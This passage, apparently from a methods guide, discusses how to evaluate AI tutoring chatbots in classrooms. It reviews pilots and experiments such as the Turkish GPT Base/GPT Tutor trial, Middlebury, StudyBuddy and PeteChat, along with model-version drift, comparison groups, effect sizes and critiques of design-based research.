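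Teachers mostly ignored or corrected the tool's scores but found many of its comments useful as a first draft. A marine biology teacher set an assessment worth 10 points, and the tool marked some students out of 20. Other students received warm comments with a low score and asked their teacher what the grade meant. In the feedback forms, 57% of the 13 teachers called the comments clear and useful, 24% called them vague or unhelpful, and 18% (about two teachers) called them wrong or misleading.

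Instant feedback rarely led students to revise. Across 33 classrooms, an average of 8.7% of students submitted work more than once. In one classroom the share was 66.7%, because the teacher had asked for a first draft and then a final version that used the AI's comments. In the terms of a conjecture map, many classrooms had the design feature (instant feedback), but the mediating process (revision) became common only where the task required it.

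Teachers liked the lists of common questions in Student Growth Insights, but they noticed that its summaries were wrong about students who spent the chat testing what the AI could do. The summaries tended to describe these students as less engaged and in need of extra help, a mistake that only someone who knew them would have caught.

### What the team changed, and what it still did not know

Teachers kept describing the discussion tool as an assistant or learning partner, not as a replacement for themselves, so the team renamed it from "AI Discussion" to "Teaching Aide". The team also rewrote the AI Tutor's system instructions so that it would guide students more with questions and take them through a task in a clearer order. Students now see two clickable suggestions for next steps after each reply.

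The suggestions address a problem in the pilot, where students who felt overwhelmed did not know what to do next. But students could click a suggestion instead of thinking for themselves, so a team would want to count how often they type their own messages after the change. Asking more questions is riskier, since some students had complained that the tool asked too many. Liu and colleagues do not date these changes or compare students' work before and after them, so the pilot can show why the team revised the tool but not whether the revisions helped.

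Teachers' own revisions are easier to follow. Classes that used the Teaching Aide several times generally had higher engagement, and teachers said they had learned to write better instructions. The report acknowledges that teachers who kept using it may simply have been more persistent or had a better first lesson.

Liu also compared the teachers' instructions with what the AI did. The platform already discouraged direct answers, but the AI gave a final answer in 7.7% of conversations when teachers repeated the rule in their own instructions, and in 16.2% when they did not. Some of those activities may have had no single answer to give away. A small test of the same task with and without the repeated rule could show in an afternoon whether repeating it made the difference.

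The report relies on teachers' accounts and platform logs. The research team did not observe the lessons or measure learning. Teachers' impressions were favourable, as 35% thought the conversations had clearly helped students learn and most of the rest saw mixed results. However, the teachers were judging activities they had designed themselves, and four of the report's nine authors work for Colleague AI. The pilot is most useful for identifying faults to look for.

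### Longer projects: PeteChat and a three-year writing tutor

The PeteChat team at Purdue worked in semester-long cycles, which left more time for analysis between versions. The team built a first tutor from course materials in 2024, put it into a Python course in 2025, and put a redesigned version into further courses in spring 2026. Before the redesign, the team coded the messages described earlier. A second coder checked 60 of them, with strong agreement (a kappa of 0.82). The team then interviewed two teaching assistants, an interface designer and a developer for 45 to 60 minutes each.

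Li and colleagues set out eight design decisions, each with the evidence for it, the planned response and how the team would build it. For example, the chats contained out-of-date course information, and the teaching assistants worried that instructors would get the blame. When the redesigned tutor answers a question about a deadline, it gives the date of its source and tells the student to check the syllabus. The assistants also wanted the tutor to explain error messages when it helps with code, and leave the repair to the student.

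Writing decisions down this way lets an outsider see that some rest on much less evidence than others. Chats and interviews both supported the limits on homework answers, but the regrading helper, which explains lost points before a student can appeal, came from the teaching assistants alone. They had a workload to reduce, and nobody interviewed a student. The developer was also a member of the design team. The format has no column for evidence that would show a decision had failed.

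*Fine-Tuning the Educational Design Process* is a three-year study of an AI writing tutor, covering schools and universities. The researchers traced more than 100 design decisions using design documents, observations, interviews and focus groups. They distinguish decisions based on values from those forced by constraints, and note that people's views of the technology changed quickly during the work.

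A useful extra column in any decision record would label each decision as a value or a constraint. In the equations class, making students try a step first is a value, and the team should keep it when the model changes. Banning questions about graphs because the chatbot misreads them is a constraint, and the team should check whether the ban is still needed whenever the model changes. Without the label, a workaround for a weak model can easily become a permanent rule after everyone has forgotten the reason for it.

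### When the supplier changes the model

If a team revises its instructions on Monday, the supplier updates the model on Wednesday and chats improve on Thursday, the team may be wrong to credit its revision. Suppliers can also change hidden instructions or safety filters without renaming the product.

Sometimes the research team itself changes the AI tool during a study. *Incorporating generative AI into a writing-intensive undergraduate course without off-loading learning* (Tate, Harnick-Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a year of design work in an engineering writing course at the University of California, Irvine. In autumn 2023, students used prepared prompts in the free version of ChatGPT. In winter they used the team's own tool, PapyrusAI, with GPT-4, and in spring three more instructors joined. By the time the paper appeared, the tool ran on GPT-4o. The team kept observations,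 meeting notes and memos written straight after interviews. Together these are a good record of how the team developed its advice, such as that students should think before they open the AI and question its first reply. But the interface and the model both changed between autumn and winter, so comparing those terms could not separate their effects.

Publication adds further delay. The Colleague AI lessons took place in spring 2025, the report came out that November and the dissertation followed in 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5 and several successors, so anyone using the pilot's results to pick a tool would be choosing among models that schools no longer need to consider.

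The most direct remedy is to fix the model version. Many suppliers let developers request a dated version, while an ordinary chatbot account usually gets the current one. The two Berkeley tutors both ran on GPT-4, a year apart, which made them easier to compare, but students in autumn 2025 were using a model first released in 2023. Students who find the class tool worse than the free one on their phones may stop using it, as some did in Washington. Suppliers also withdraw old versions eventually, so the team should check that its version will be available until the last lesson.

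PeteChat uses a locally hosted model from the open Llama 3 family, so the model changes only when the team decides to change it. Hosting a model locally requires hardware and staff to maintain it, and usually means using a weaker model.

A team that cannot keep the tool on one version can at least detect changes by asking it the same test questions every week. Floe Project's *Approaches to Designing AI* similarly suggests that developers could continuously run education test sets on the models behind their products. For the equations class, 20 student messages from earlier chats would be enough, including a few that demand the answer. The researcher sends each message five times and marks whether each reply gives the solution away. At half a minute each, marking the 100 replies takes about 50 minutes.

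A weekly sample of 100 replies is enough to catch a large change but not a small one. If the chatbot gives away the answer in 10 of 100 replies one week, chance could put the next week's count between about 2 and 18. A jump to 25 would therefore be a clear warning, but a rise to 14 could be chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many replies. The team could have a model mark the replies, but it would have to keep that model's version fixed too, or a change in the marking will look like a change in the chatbot.

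If the test shows a sudden change, the team records the date, analyses the chats from before and after separately, and asks the supplier what happened. If most lessons are still to come, starting a new cycle may be simplest. Keeping the parts of the design separate makes this easier. Schwartz, who taught four versions of a course on generative AI, built it from independent modules and could replace a tool in one without rewriting the others.

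If the team publishes the weekly test's messages and results, along with the chatbot's exact version and instructions, a school reading the study a year later can send the same messages to its own chatbot and see how much its behaviour differs from what the study recorded. The team should leave a few messages unpublished, because a developer who has seen them all can tune a product to pass the test.

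## Measuring what students learned and choosing a comparison

After a few cycles, the equations team will know from the chats whether students try a step before they get a hint. The team will still need a test taken without the chatbot to find out whether those students can solve an equation alone, and a comparison group to find out whether they would have learned to do so anyway.

### Four things "it works" can mean

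A school that asks whether an AI tool works may get an answer about any of four outcomes.

| Outcome | In the equations class | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Students say the chatbot helped | Whether it did |
| Use | Students open it and send messages | Whether they do any algebra |
| Performance with the tool | Worksheets come back correct | Who did the work |
| Performance later without it | Students solve ten similar equations alone a week later | Whether they would have managed anyway |

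Only the last row is about learning. Learning is also the hardest to measure, and many projects, including the Colleague AI pilot, end before measuring it.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that measured all four outcomes. The researchers ran it in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, and a journal published the results in 2025. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops.

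The school places most students in classes at random, and the researchers gave each class one of three arrangements for the practice period. Some classes had only their books and notes. Some had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, and others had GPT Tutor, which had instructions to give hints but not the solution. Teachers had also given GPT Tutor the correct answer to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

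The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details. Scores here are out of 100.

| Outcome | Measure | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Exam minutes students would give up to have AI help, compared with the no-AI classes | 2.2 more | 3.7 more |
| Use | What students typed | Mostly the question itself or a request for the answer | More messages, with more attempts at a solution |
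| Performance with the tool | Practice score (28.4 without AI) | 13.7 higher | 36.1 higher |
| Performance without the tool | Exam score (32.1 without AI) | 5.4 lower | 0.4 lower |

Both tools raised practice scores, GPT Base by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, however, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had used only books and notes, while those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same as that group. The margin of error for GPT Tutor runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

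The 17% is a fall of 5.4 points, from 32.1 to 26.7, or about 0.2 standard deviations. A simpler comparison, which the researchers registered before they saw the results, showed a fall of 3.5 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

The model is also old. When the researchers gave GPT Base each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time, whereas current models would solve nearly all of them. A more accurate model might explain the mathematics better, but it would also be more useful for copying. Bastani and colleagues found that when GPT Base reasoned wrongly about a practice problem, students scored lower on that problem, with no detectable effect on the matching exam problem. That suggests students did worse because they had copied answers, not because the chatbot had taught them wrong methods. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school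 math learning* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Sungu, one of the researchers, as saying they had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering". The figures poorly predict the effect of a tutor in 2026, but they show that practice scores and exam scores can move in opposite directions.

*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of this split among 148 students learning to write mathematical proofs. Access to an AI tutor improved their homework but made no significant difference to their exam results.

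### Testing again a week later

The Turkish exam came straight after the practice, so it could not measure what students remembered later. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested students twice. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3% (an effect size of 0.28). A week later the lead was 3.9 points (an effect size of 0.21), which could plausibly be due to chance.

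These students had an ordinary chatbot without a tutor's instructions, and they seem to have learned more with it. That doesn't necessarily contradict the Turkish result, because undergraduates reading about gene editing are doing a different task from teenagers practising mathematics. The undergraduates also used the chatbot differently, most often to have a concept explained. A few (9% of those who used AI, so probably fewer than ten students) had it write for them instead. Their essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of the group without AI, but a week later, writing alone, they scored 0.14 standard deviations below that group. Very few students used the chatbot this way, and they had chosen to do so, but a team that marked only the first essay would have ranked them at the top.

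A test that bans AI needs supervision. At Middlebury, students who had been allowed AI while learning were more likely to break the rules in the test that followed. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted breaking them, the effect fell from 0.28 to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, which makes the delayed test more trustworthy as well as more relevant. For the equations class, a pencil-and-paper test in the classroom would be enough.

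### What people believe they learned

Students both overestimate and underestimate these effects. In Turkey, students who used GPT Base did worse on the exam but did not think they had learned less. Those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they had not. At Middlebury, AI raised test scores, but students' ratings of their own knowledge stayed the same. Students who had worked without AI guessed that it would have added 25.5 points to their score a week later, more than six times the measured gain. The rise in self-rated AI literacy in the Tennessee courses therefore cannot replace a test.

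Self-reports of use are not much better. The Middlebury chat logs show that 29% of students who were allowed AI had it draft text, but only 17% said so.

When a tool is for teachers, their opinion of it is even less direct evidence of what students learned. FutureEd describes a draft study, *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, that followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a Turkish school chain in spring 2025. Sungu, who also worked on this study, suspects that teachers let AI produce materials with very little input from them, and that the quality suffered.

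### StudyBuddy and its satisfied lecturers

Yunus, Gay and Lee (2025), in *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness*, describe a project in which teachers liked the AI tool they used, but the exam results were hard to interpret. In a survey and interviews, twenty lecturers at a vocational institute in Singapore said that students struggled with the volume of material before exams and kept asking the same questions. In 90-minute workshops, groups of four to six lecturers compared possible solutions and scored a chatbot at 18 out of 20, ahead of a mobile app (14) and an improved version of the existing learning platform (11).

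The result was StudyBuddy, which looked up course documents, explained ideas step by step and supplied multiple-choice questions on request. Lecturers used it with their students in the weeks before exams, then answered the survey again.

The largest change was in whether lecturers felt they had enough time and resources to give every student personal feedback. Their average rating rose from 2.15 to 4.10 on a five-point scale. Lecturers also said they got fewer repeated questions, and one said students had done "a lot better" in the exams.

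A rise of nearly two points is unlikely to be noise. But the ratings came from lecturers who had helped design the tool, with no other lecturers for comparison, and they measure how much time the lecturers felt they had. Nobody counted how much feedback students received, and the exams are the only evidence about learning.

### Two comparison cohorts, two verdicts

Students took a 45-mark exam in each of two modules. The last column of this table is calculated from the published means and standard deviations. It weights both groups equally because the exam tables do not give the sizes of the comparison groups.

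| Module and group | Mean mark | Mean, % | Standard deviation | StudyBuddy group's lead, as an effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software Development Practices** | | | | |
| With StudyBuddy (103 students) | 30.98 | 68.8 | 7.27 | – |
| Cohort A, without | 23.11 | 51.4 | 8.77 | 0.98 |
| Cohort B, without | 30.60 | 68.0 | 6.71 | 0.05 |
| **AI Ethics and Bias** | | | | |
| With StudyBuddy | 17.04 | 37.9 | 4.70 | – |
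| Control group, without | 17.43 | 38.7 | 5.15 | −0.08 |

StudyBuddy looks like one of the most successful teaching tools anyone has tested when the comparison is cohort A, but it made no difference compared with cohort B. A college with data on only one of these cohorts would have reached a confident conclusion, whichever cohort it had.

Cohorts A and B also differ by almost 17 percentage points, although neither had the chatbot. A gap as large as StudyBuddy's best result can therefore arise without it. Yunus and colleagues do not explain the difference, which might have come from the students, the lecturers or the timetable.

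Yunus and colleagues acknowledge that they had no pretest and offer two explanations for the exam marks. Students with StudyBuddy may have started at the level of cohort A and improved by about 17 points, or they may have started at the level of cohort B and stayed there. The researchers lean towards the second because the chats looked superficial to them. The marks also fit a third explanation, which they do not discuss. The students may have been stronger than cohort B to begin with and done worse than they would have without the chatbot, as the GPT Base students did in Turkey.

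Marks from an earlier exam would have helped to separate them. Suppose that cohort A had averaged 51% on an earlier exam and cohort B 67% (these figures are invented). If the StudyBuddy group had averaged 52%, its later 68.8% would look like a real gain. If the group had averaged 67%, the chatbot probably changed little, and if it had averaged 75%, the fall would be a cause for concern. Most schools and colleges already have marks like these, so a baseline may take no lesson time.

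The second module had a proper control group, and the difference between the groups was close to zero. But the exam was so hard that it might have missed an improvement. Students with and without StudyBuddy both averaged 19% on the application questions. When nearly everyone scores near the bottom of the scale, students who have learned a little more may still score almost nothing. A team can avoid this by trying its test on a few students from another class and replacing questions that almost everyone gets right or wrong.

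Yunus and colleagues also look for benefits question by question, which is risky with only five application questions. They conclude that AI helped with the most demanding tasks, because the average mark on one advanced question rose from 1.72 to 2.07 out of 5. But the average mark on the other question at the same level fell from 1.15 to 0.83.

### The 0.72 that should have been 3.41

Yunus and colleagues report one more benefit in the software module, which is that exam marks were far more precise for the students who had used StudyBuddy. They base this on the standard error of measurement, which estimates how much one student's mark would vary if the student could take equivalent exams again and again. The paper gives the formula, in which α is a measure of how consistently the questions rank students:

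Standard error of measurement = standard deviation × √(1 − α)

It reports 3.80 marks for cohort A, 3.53 for cohort B and 0.72 for the StudyBuddy group, and suggests that AI tools "may contribute to more reliable assessment outcomes".

For the StudyBuddy group, the standard deviation was 7.27 and α was 0.78, so the formula gives a standard error of measurement of 7.27 × √0.22, or about 3.41. The reported 0.72 matches the standard error of the *mean*, which describes how precisely a sample estimates the group's average. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of students, and 7.27 / √103 is about 0.72. Both statistics are often abbreviated SEM, so someone most likely copied the wrong one from a spreadsheet.

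Another check comes from the paper's own tables, which give errors of 1.78 marks on one section of the exam and 2.68 on the other for the same students. The error on the whole exam could hardly be smaller than either of these, and if the errors in the two sections are independent, it would be √(1.78² + 2.68²), or about 3.2 marks.

With the corrected figure, the StudyBuddy group's error is about 10% below cohort A's and 3% below cohort B's, instead of about 80% below both. The remaining differences need no explanation. Readers of AI studies should redo at least one such calculation, starting with the most surprising number.

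### What counting phrases can show

To explain why marks had not risen, Yunus and colleagues examined the 1,674 messages that students sent the chatbot in 269 conversations. In 672 messages (40.1%), they found phrases they took as signs of dependency, most often "give me" (368 times) and "answer" (306 times). Only 25 messages (1.5%) asked the chatbot to verify something. About a quarter of messages were very short, and 81.9% had no clear connection to the modules. They conclude that students relied on the chatbot without learning to think for themselves.

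Some of them probably did. But StudyBuddy had a bank of practice questions that students could request, so "give me five questions on testing" is a sensible way to revise. "Is my answer right?" contains one of the dependency words, but a student who asks it has tried the problem and wants to check the answer. StudyBuddy also had instructions to set short quizzes, so a student who replies "B" has done what the designers wanted, even though the message is extremely short and has no visible connection to any module. A low count of verification requests doesn't show that students trusted everything either, since they could check a reply against their notes without typing anything.

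The team could have tested its phrase list in an afternoon. Two people would read 100 flagged messages and 100 unflagged ones, without knowing which were which, and mark those in which a student wanted an answer without doing any work. If, hypothetically, they marked only 55 of the flagged messages, the 40.1% would fall to about 22%, plus any such messages the phrase list had missed. At Middlebury, a research assistant read every conversation and judged whether the AI had worked with the student or done the work for them. A language model then labelled the same conversations, and its labels matched 82% to 87% of the assistant's judgments.

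Even perfect labels would not have explained the exam results, because the StudyBuddy chats were anonymous and nobody could check whether students who demanded answers got lower marks. Code numbers like the equations team's would have let the researchers match chats to marks. The claim that weaker students became more dependent rests on lecturers' impressions, and lecturers also said that weaker students gained confidence and asked better questions. The paper cites a slight rise in how well the exam questions separated strong and weak students as evidence that the gap between them widened, but the spread of marks in the same module narrowed.

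### Choosing whom to compare with

Every comparison answers a slightly different question.

| The equations class compared with | What a higher score would suggest | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Its own scores before the lessons | Students improved | Most teaching produces some improvement |
| Last year's class | This year's students did better | Year groups differ, as cohorts A and B may have |
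| Another class with the usual lesson | The new lesson beats the usual one | Classes and teachers differ |
| Another class with printed hint cards | The chatbot beats a cheaper form of help | Classes and teachers differ |
| Students using the previous version of the chatbot | The revision helped | Both versions may be worse than no chatbot |

The comparison in the last row is tempting for a design team because the team always has a previous version. In the Turkish experiment, students who had used GPT Tutor scored about 5 points higher on the exam than those who had used GPT Base. A team that compared only the two chatbots would have concluded that GPT Tutor was a success, although students with books and notes did just as well as those who had used it.

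Contractor and Reyes point out that many AI studies compare the tool with a demanding alternative, such as a human tutor or a physics class built around active learning. A headline of "no difference" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the comparison was. Matching a good human tutor is an excellent result, but if a tool only matches an ordinary worksheet, teachers have a reason to keep the worksheet. The equations team could give its printed hint cards to a whole class as a comparison, which would show whether the chatbot adds anything beyond a well-designed worksheet with some help.

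The two groups should also have the same amount of time. If students with the chatbot get three lessons on equations and the others get two, the extra lesson may account for the gain. At Middlebury, both groups had the same time limit and took about equally long, so extra study time cannot explain the result.

A comparison group can pick up parts of the treatment. In the UK classroom trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages before students saw them. The tutors may then have used ideas from those messages in the sessions they taught alone, which would make the AI's advantage look smaller. The same could happen in a school if one teacher takes both the chatbot class and the comparison class. The paper recommends that future studies give each student one kind of support throughout, follow students for several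 months, and use standardised tests from outside the project.

Students who do not use AI at all are also hard to find. More than 80% of Middlebury's students had already adopted it when the experiment began. Students in a class "without the tool" may use ChatGPT at home, in which case the study compares the school's chatbot with whatever students use on their own. A school may care most about that comparison, but the team has to know which comparison it is making. It should ask the comparison class what AI they used, and assume that students will underreport it a little.

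Sometimes a team can compare tasks instead of people. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used ten years of records from ALEKS, a learning platform owned by their employer, McGraw Hill. Students can easily paste word problems into a chatbot, but interactive graph problems are harder to hand over. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. Comparing these problems with the graph problems helped separate the effect of chatbots from other things that might have made students work faster. The equations team could make a similar comparison by including a few questions on another topic, taught in the same weeks, that the chatbot refused to discuss. If scores on both topics rise equally,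 the chatbot is probably not the reason.

### Why 600 students can be too few

Students in the same class share a teacher, a timetable and classmates, so their scores tend to be alike. Thirty students from one class therefore provide less information than thirty from thirty different schools. The *intraclass correlation* measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in scores that lies between classes. It is 0 if classes differ no more than random groups of students would, and 1 if students always get the same score as their classmates.

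Take an invented study with 20 classes of 30 students, in which chance gives the chatbot to ten of the classes. Suppose the intraclass correlation is 0.15. The *design effect* is the factor by which the grouping inflates the variance of the result:

Design effect = 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.15 = 5.35

The study has 600 students, but it is only as informative as one with 600 / 5.35, or about 112, independent students. The smallest effect that it would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

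2.8 × √(4 × 5.35 / 600) = 0.53

The 4 comes from splitting students equally between two groups. The 2.8 assumes a large number of classes. With only 20 classes, a more careful calculation uses about 2.96 instead and gives 0.56. An analyst who ignored the grouping of students into classes would expect to detect an effect as small as 0.23.

Changing the invented design shows what helps, using the simpler formula throughout.

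| Design | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|
| 20 classes of 30 | 0.53 |
| 20 classes of 60 | 0.51 |
| 40 classes of 30 | 0.37 |
| 20 classes of 30, with an earlier test that explains 60% of the variation in final scores | 0.33 |
| 3 classes of 30, with chance dividing the students inside each class | 0.54 |

Doubling the number of classes makes a comparison much more precise than doubling the size of every class, which has almost no effect. A second reason to collect baseline marks is that they can improve precision even more than doubling the number of classes, provided they predict differences between classes as well as between students.

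The bottom row is the most useful for a small team. If students are randomly assigned within each class, both groups have the same teachers and lessons, and three classes can do about as well as twenty. However, students talk to each other and look at each other's screens. This design works better for comparing two versions of a chatbot, which look alike, than for comparing a chatbot with nothing.

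In the Turkish data, the margin of error for GPT Tutor's effect on practice scores was nearly 80% wider when Bastani and colleagues allowed for the clustering of students in classes than when they allowed only for repeated scores from the same student. For GPT Base's effect on exam scores, it was about 20% wider.

The calculation also helps to make sense of StudyBuddy. With an intraclass correlation of 0.15, two classes of 30 taught in exactly the same way would still differ by half a standard deviation or more about 40% of the time. A team that compares one chatbot class with one ordinary class cannot tell such a difference from an effect of the chatbot, however many questions are on the test.

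### How large an effect to expect

Whether 0.53 is good enough depends on how much school programmes usually achieve. By an old rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that effects that are small by this standard are large for programmes in real schools. The median effect across 747 randomised trials was 0.10. Kraft counts effects under 0.05 as small and those over 0.20 as large, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

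Similarly, *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023) reports that 36% of effects from such trials were below 0.05. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* covers 141 large trials in Britain and the United States with more than 1.2 million students. The average effect was 0.06, and the typical confidence interval was 0.30 wide. As a result, many of these trials could not show whether a programme was useful, despite their size.

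Experiments with AI have found somewhat larger effects. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments and got an average effect of 0.19, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Their own experiment found 0.28, which they call large by the standards of education research. But their first test had five questions on a topic that students had studied minutes earlier, whereas Kraft's figures come from standardised tests that may cover a year's work. Scores are much easier to raise on a narrow test than on a broad one, so a team should compare its result with studies that used a similar test.

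If a chatbot's true effect were 0.19, the invented study of 20 classes would detect it only about one time in six. Only an estimate of about 0.37 or more would be statistically significant, so any significant effect the team published would be at least about twice as large as the real one. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10, the study would need about 560 classes, or about 220 with the earlier test.

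Design teams don't have that many classes, so they should not use statistical significance to decide whether to keep a tool. They can report the difference and the range of effects that fit the data. Suppose the equations team randomly divides the students within each of three classes, and those with the chatbot finish 0.2 standard deviations ahead. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.18 to 0.58, so the chatbot might do slight harm, have little effect, or help more than most human tutoring does. A study of this size would usually fail to detect a harm as large as the one GPT Base caused in Turkey.

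## Judging whether the tool caused the result

Suppose that in October the equations class averages 60% on a test taken without the chatbot. In March the same teacher gives the lessons to another class, which averages 68%. In between, the researcher has rewritten the chatbot's instructions, the supplier has updated the model, and the teacher has rewritten the worksheet and had some practice. Nobody knows yet whether the improved chatbot contributed to the eight-point rise.

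### Several changes at once

| What might explain the eight points | What would help to separate it from the rest |
|---|---|
| The new instructions | Giving half of one class the old instructions and half the new |
| The new worksheet | Using both worksheets with the same chatbot |
| The teacher's practice | Having a teacher who is new to the lessons use the March version |
| The new model | Running the weekly test messages before and after the update |
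| Stronger students in March | Marks from an exam before the lessons |
| An easier test or kinder marking | The same questions, with both sets of papers marked together |
| Novelty, or help from the researcher | Later lessons, and lessons without the researcher |
| Chance | More classes |

The team should start with the last row. With 25 students in each class and a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points either way, even before allowing for differences between whole classes. Earlier exam marks are the next easiest check. The March class, like the StudyBuddy students, may have been stronger from the start.

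The chats can make one explanation more plausible than another. If students wrote a first step far more often in March, the new instructions become a more likely cause. But the teacher may also have started each March lesson by telling everyone to try a line first, which would produce the same change in the chats.

Some of these checks will be impossible by March, for example because the supplier has withdrawn the old model. The team can then report only that the March lessons as a whole coincided with higher scores, and list everything that changed. Easterday, Rees Lewis and Gerber (2016) similarly note in *The logic of the theoretical and practical products of design research* that a working prototype does not show which of its features are necessary.

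### What the critics said

Researchers were arguing about this problem long before classrooms had chatbots. Brown worried about how researchers would choose from the huge amounts of data they collected in the "blooming, buzzing confusion" of a classroom, because they could easily base a claim on a few engaging but atypical transcripts. The equations team has the same problem. If 50 students each send ten messages in each of six lessons, the team has 3,000 messages, and it could find ten impressive ones whether or not the chatbot helped anybody.

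In *On the science of education design studies*, Shavelson, Phillips and colleagues (2003) criticized many design studies for presenting their findings as a story. A study might report, for example, that students struggled, the team added a rule, and students began to think. The story may be true, but it would read just as well if the students had improved for some other reason. Shavelson and colleagues wrote that "there is nothing in narrative form that guarantees veracity". They wanted researchers to match methods to questions as a project develops, combining methods for discovering what is happening with methods for checking a claim.

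Kelly (2004), whom Sandoval quotes, complained that design research had no "argumentative grammar", a standard line of reasoning connecting a method's data to its claims. In a randomised trial, the reasoning is that random assignment made the groups alike, so if they later differ by more than chance can explain, the treatment caused the difference. A reader can check that argument without knowing any algebra, but to accept the claim about the March lessons, the reader has to trust the team's account of everything that happened between October and March.

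Chris Dede, also writing in 2004, complained that some designs are so vague that they cannot fail. Researchers can blame every disappointing result on "defects in implementation" and never give up the design. Easterday and colleagues quote his remark that he would hesitate to hire an engineer whose design was just a promise to follow Newton's laws. Dede also thought that researchers without a clear theory collect too much data. In some studies, he wrote, about the first 5% of the data would have been enough to reach the findings.

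The Colleague AI pilot reached the kind of conclusion Dede had in mind. Liu and colleagues write that generative AI can support teaching "when it is thoughtfully designed, contextualised by teachers, and integrated into existing routines". That may well be right, but if a lesson goes badly, someone can always decide afterwards that the teacher did not integrate the tool properly. To make the claim testable, the team would have to say beforehand what proper integration looks like, then look hard for lessons that had it and still failed.

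### Which replies hold up

One reply to Kelly is that a researcher can follow a process closely enough to see what caused a result. Suppose the chatbot asks a student for the first step in solving 3(x − 2) = 12, and the student types 3x − 2 = 12. The chatbot asks what the 3 multiplies. The student types 3x − 6 = 12, then expands the bracket correctly in the next problem without a hint. The researcher sitting beside the student notes that nobody else spoke to the student.

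This is good evidence that the question led to the correction, but much weaker evidence that the student learned more than they would have without the chatbot. The teacher might have explained brackets to the whole class five minutes later. Tracing a process works best for showing how a design fails. For example, one clear chat is enough to show that a student can get a full solution by typing "idk" four times.

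Sandoval offered the conjecture map as an answer to Kelly. The map supplies a line of reasoning, but each arrow in it still needs its own evidence, and it cannot show what would have happened to the same students without the tool.

Another reply is that design researchers test their ideas by reusing them. Svihla notes in *Advances in Design-Based Research* that some people think the method can generate conjectures about learning but not validate them. She answers that repeated rounds make a conjecture built into a design testable, because each round puts the theory "in harm's way", a phrase she takes from Cobb and his co-authors.

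A successful prediction is convincing evidence if it could have failed. The equations team might predict that copying will fall when it adds the first-step rule, return when it removes the rule for two lessons, and fall again when it restores it. If all three happen, few other explanations fit, since the teacher's growing experience would not make copying return and then fall again. The test works only for behaviour that reverses easily. Students who have learned to expand a bracket will not forget how when the rule is removed, and some may keep trying a first step out of habit, so the prediction could fail even though the rule had helped them.

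Zheng (2015), in *A systematic literature review of design-based research from 2004 to 2013*, examined 162 papers and found that half ran only one cycle. About 60% reported what the researchers had revised. None of these papers concerns a modern chatbot, but no study with a single cycle can cite repeated cycles as evidence that the tool caused the result.

Researchers also disagreed about whether the method as a whole delivers what it promises. Anderson and Shattuck (2012), in *A Decade of Progress in Education Research?*, reviewed the five most cited articles from each year of the previous decade and found "limited evidence for guarded optimism". Zheng reports that they worked from the abstracts of 47 papers. McKenney and Reeves (2013), in *Systematic Review of Design-Based Research Progress*, replied that judging progress would require analysing full reports, examining both the tools and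 the theory that the research produced, and ideally questioning the people involved.

McKenney and Reeves were right about the review, because abstracts seldom list which predictions failed and much-cited articles are unlikely to be typical. But their objection only weakens the evidence for optimism and adds no new evidence. Even if the method usually led to good tools, that would not show that a particular chatbot had raised a particular class's scores.

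So the replies succeed for some claims and not others.

| Claim about the equations class | What is enough to support it |
|---|---|
| Students can use the chatbot as an answer key | One clear chat |
| The chatbot's question led this student to correct the step | The chat, the worksheet and a note from someone who was there |
| The first-step rule reduces copying in this class | Copying that falls and returns as the team predicted, or random assignment |
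| The chatbot raised scores a week later | A comparison group, preferably one that chance selected |

A team that has evidence for the third row should not write its abstract about the fourth.

### When the designers are also the judges

Researchers who have spent a year working on a chatbot know it better than anyone else, so they notice problems that an outsider would miss. But they also want it to work, and Zheng repeats the doubt that researchers can give a reliable account of something they have designed, developed and put into use themselves. Even if nobody cheats, that wish can influence the findings, because the researchers choose the test, decide which absent students to leave out, interpret ambiguous chats and pick which cycles to write up.

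A team can produce an apparent gain just by choosing which cycles to report. Suppose it runs five cycles, each with a class of 25, and none of its revisions makes any difference. With the same spread of scores as before, the gap between the lowest and highest class averages would be about nine points on average. If the team reports the worst cycle as "before" and the best as "after", it can show its eight-point gain even though no revision helped. Reporting every cycle prevents this selection.

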